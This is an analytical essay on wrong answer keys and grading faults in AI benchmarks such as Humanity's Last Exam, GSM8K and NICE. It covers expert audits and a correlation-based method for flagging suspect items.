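Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected from experts. According to Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a question went to review only if leading language models failed to answer it correctly. Experts then reviewed it in two stages, and the makers later invited the public to report errors.

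Keeping only questions that models get wrong makes a benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. That leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones, because a model that gives the true answer to a bad question is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% before review. If reviewers then catch half of the bad questions and keep everything else, the share is still about 12%.

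HLE's reviewers also spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. A few minutes may be enough to see that a question is clear and suitably advanced, but checking a specialised claim in biology can take hours.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (Ríos 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. A published paper can be wrong or out of date, so a contradicted answer isn't necessarily an error, but such contradictions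 shouldn't happen often for questions with clear answers. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

The makers, Phan and colleagues, responded with their own check. A revised version of their paper reported an expert disagreement rate of 18% for a similar subset of questions. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's approach. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how they counted dissent. OpenAI's rule for SWE-bench also let one rater exclude an item, so the 25% figure is the fairer comparison with that case.

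Even 18% is hard to reconcile with the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which still describes each solution as unambiguous and easily verifiable.

Wrong keys distort results more as models improve. Suppose that 18% of HLE's keys are wrong and that models always fail those questions. In early 2025, when the best score was 8%, wrong keys would have caused 18 of every 92 failures, or about 20%. In November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, they would have caused 18 of every 26, or about 70%. Other subjects may have fewer errors than biology and chemistry, so the true share could be much lower.

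Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* calls the highest score that errors allow the "noise ceiling". To prepare for this ceiling, the makers created HLE-Rolling, which they have kept correcting with internal checks and feedback from outside experts and the public. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so a change in a model's score between versions doesn't reflect only the corrections.

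In 2026 HLE's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes it in the company's current index of model ability and lists the original HLE as a legacy evaluation. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in the company's tests that October. An audit of the new set could usefully begin with the questions the best models miss.

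### Finding suspect items from response patterns

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses many models' answers to decide which items experts should read first. Its reasoning starts from the usual practice of summarising a model's results by its total score.

1. If the total contains everything that the answers reveal about a model's ability, a single ability *θ* must underlie them.
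2. The chance of a correct answer then follows the simple model used earlier to explain bias, in which it depends only on *θ* and the item's difficulty.
3. A model with more of this ability is more likely to get every item right, whatever its difficulty.
4. Any two items should therefore have a positive correlation across models, or at least not a negative one.

In symbols, if *X<sub>j</sub>* is 1 when a model gets item *j* right and 0 when it doesn't, and *p<sub>j</sub>* is the chance of a right answer,

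$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(p_j(\theta),\, p_k(\theta)\big) \ge 0$$

The covariance can't be negative because *p<sub>j</sub>* and *p<sub>k</sub>* both rise with *θ*.

A wrong answer key can make strong models score worse on an item than weak ones. In one item from the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, a $20,000 car depreciates at 21% a year, and the task is to find its price after three years. The key's answer is $7,400, which comes from subtracting $4,200 each year. A model that correctly takes 21% of the remaining value each year gets about $9,861 and is marked wrong. Suppose 4 of the 40 strongest models and 12 of the 40 weakest give the key's answer. The correlation between being strong and being marked right is then −0.25, compared with 0.31 for a sound item that 32 of the strong models and 20 of the weak ones get right.

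Truong and colleagues calculate three statistics for each item, and a low or negative value on any of them makes the item suspect.

| Statistic | What it measures | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average tetrachoric correlation | How strongly the item is related to each other item on average, assuming a continuous ability behind right and wrong answers | Unstable when some combination of answers never occurs |
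| Item scalability | The item's combined covariance with all other items, relative to chance variation | Depends on the mix of difficulties, and its cutoffs are arbitrary |
| Item-total correlation | How closely success on the item follows the total score | Can't be as high for very easy or very hard items |

For each of nine benchmarks, experts read the 50 items ranked as most suspicious by tetrachoric correlation. In the best case, they confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 (84%). In GSM8K, they found 16 faulty items that an earlier revision had missed. That revision had labelled 88 of 997 items invalid, so 50 items chosen at random would have included four or five of those on average.

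The 84% comes from a single benchmark, and the experts examined only items flagged for unusual statistics. They may have expected faults and so found them too readily. Mixing in unflagged items, without telling the experts which were which, would have shown how often they objected to items with normal statistics.

Response patterns also reveal faults that no rater could find by reading an item and its key. Another GSM8K item asks how much 20 popsicles and four ice cream bars cost. The key, 7, is right, but the automatic grader marked "$7.00" wrong. Truong and colleagues looked at the first 100 GSM8K items and found problems with about 30, nearly all of them grading faults of this kind. Such errors can change a ranking. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second-highest after GSM8K was revised.

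Some flagged items involve disputed values. In one item from a Thai exam, a doctor is hurrying to an emergency when the national anthem begins and people are expected to stand still. According to the answer key, the doctor should run by a route where nobody will see. The expert reviewer, a native Thai speaker, thought that morally the doctor should take the quickest route. A rating panel might well have caught this item. Truong and colleagues warn that cultural ambiguity may not show up in the statistics, for example when all the models have learned the same convention.

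The method, like a test for differential item functioning (DIF), needs many varied test takers. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

### When a benchmark measures several abilities

Sound items can correlate negatively if a benchmark measures two abilities and models that are good at one tend to be poor at the other. Truong and colleagues show this by giving each item a set of weights for the abilities it requires, so that two items can correlate negatively if their weights differ enough. A low value may therefore mean that an item is faulty or that it measures something the rest of the benchmark doesn't.

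NICE has this difficulty because Qi and colleagues designed it to measure 11 dimensions. Among the five models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did best overall but worst on communication, while Claude Opus 4.7 did best on communication and worst overall. The two sets of scores correlate at about −0.95. Qi and colleagues conclude that communication seems to be a relatively independent skill. If we assumed a single ability, the same pattern would flag many of the communication items for checking. Five models are too few to settle which interpretation is right, especially since communication is the most striking of 11 dimensions.

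### NICE's ratings and its human test takers

The table lists the NICE panel's average reliability ratings, from highest to lowest, beside the match rates of the 14 people in the comparison group and the five models.

| Dimension | Rated reliability | People matching the key | Models matching the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 4.5 | 58% | 72% |
| Social understanding | 4.4 | 82% | 81% |
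| Observational imitation | 4.4 | 61% | 64% |
| Adaptive learning | 4.4 | 68% | 79% |
| Social responsibility | 4.4 | 73% | 90% |
| Social perception | 4.3 | 67% | 79% |
| Relationship management | 4.3 | 85% | 85% |
| Sociocultural intelligence | 4.3 | 71% | 67% |
| Moral and ethical intelligence | 4.3 | 73% | 72% |
| Emotional utilization | 4.1 | 83% | 96% |
| Communication | 4.0 | 52% | 43% |

The correlation of 0.06 between rated reliability and people's match rates depends heavily on communication, the dimension that is lowest on both. Without it, the correlation is −0.62, so people's match rates were somewhat higher on dimensions that the raters had scored lower. For the models, the correlation is 0.30 with communication and −0.49 without it.

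These figures are too imprecise to show that the ratings were useless. With 11 dimensions, a correlation of 0.06 is compatible with a true value from about −0.56 to 0.64. The ratings also cover a narrow range, from 4.0 to 4.5, and averages for whole dimensions can hide a relationship at the level of single items. Self-consistency may just be a difficult dimension for people.

People and models tend to struggle with the same dimensions, and their match rates have a correlation of 0.80. Difficulty could also explain this pattern, but so could doubtful answer keys, which would lower both groups' match rates. This matters most for communication, which Qi and colleagues present as a consistent weakness of leading models. Communication had the lowest rated reliability and the lowest match rates for both people and models, so doubtful keys are a serious alternative explanation for the models' poor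 results.

Several of Qi and colleagues' arguments for a real weakness in the models don't rule out faulty items as the explanation. All five models scored lowest on communication, which rules out a problem with one model but not with the items. The models also tended to fail the same items in every run. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign of systematic behaviour, but a model that gives the same sensible answer to an item whose answer key is wrong will also fail it every time.

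The results for narrower skills are more helpful. On multi-turn communication, which requires keeping a long conversation consistent, the five models trailed people by an average of 52.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 got all of these items right, so the models averaged at least 20% and people at least 72%. Because so many people reached the keyed answers on their own, the key is unlikely to be badly wrong, and the other models' weakness here is probably real, though there are only a few items.

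If people matched the key on at least 72% of the multi-turn items but only 52% of all the communication items, they must have done worse on the rest. The models beat people by 21 points on mixed communication, one of the other skills. Any doubtful keys are more likely to be among these other items.

The individual rankings would help find faulty items. Suppose seven of the 14 people match the key on an item. If the other seven all choose the same different order, the key may be wrong or the situation may have a second reasonable reading. If their answers are spread over the five remaining orders, the item is more likely to be hard or confusing. Qi and colleagues already have these rankings, so they could check every item this way without testing anyone else.
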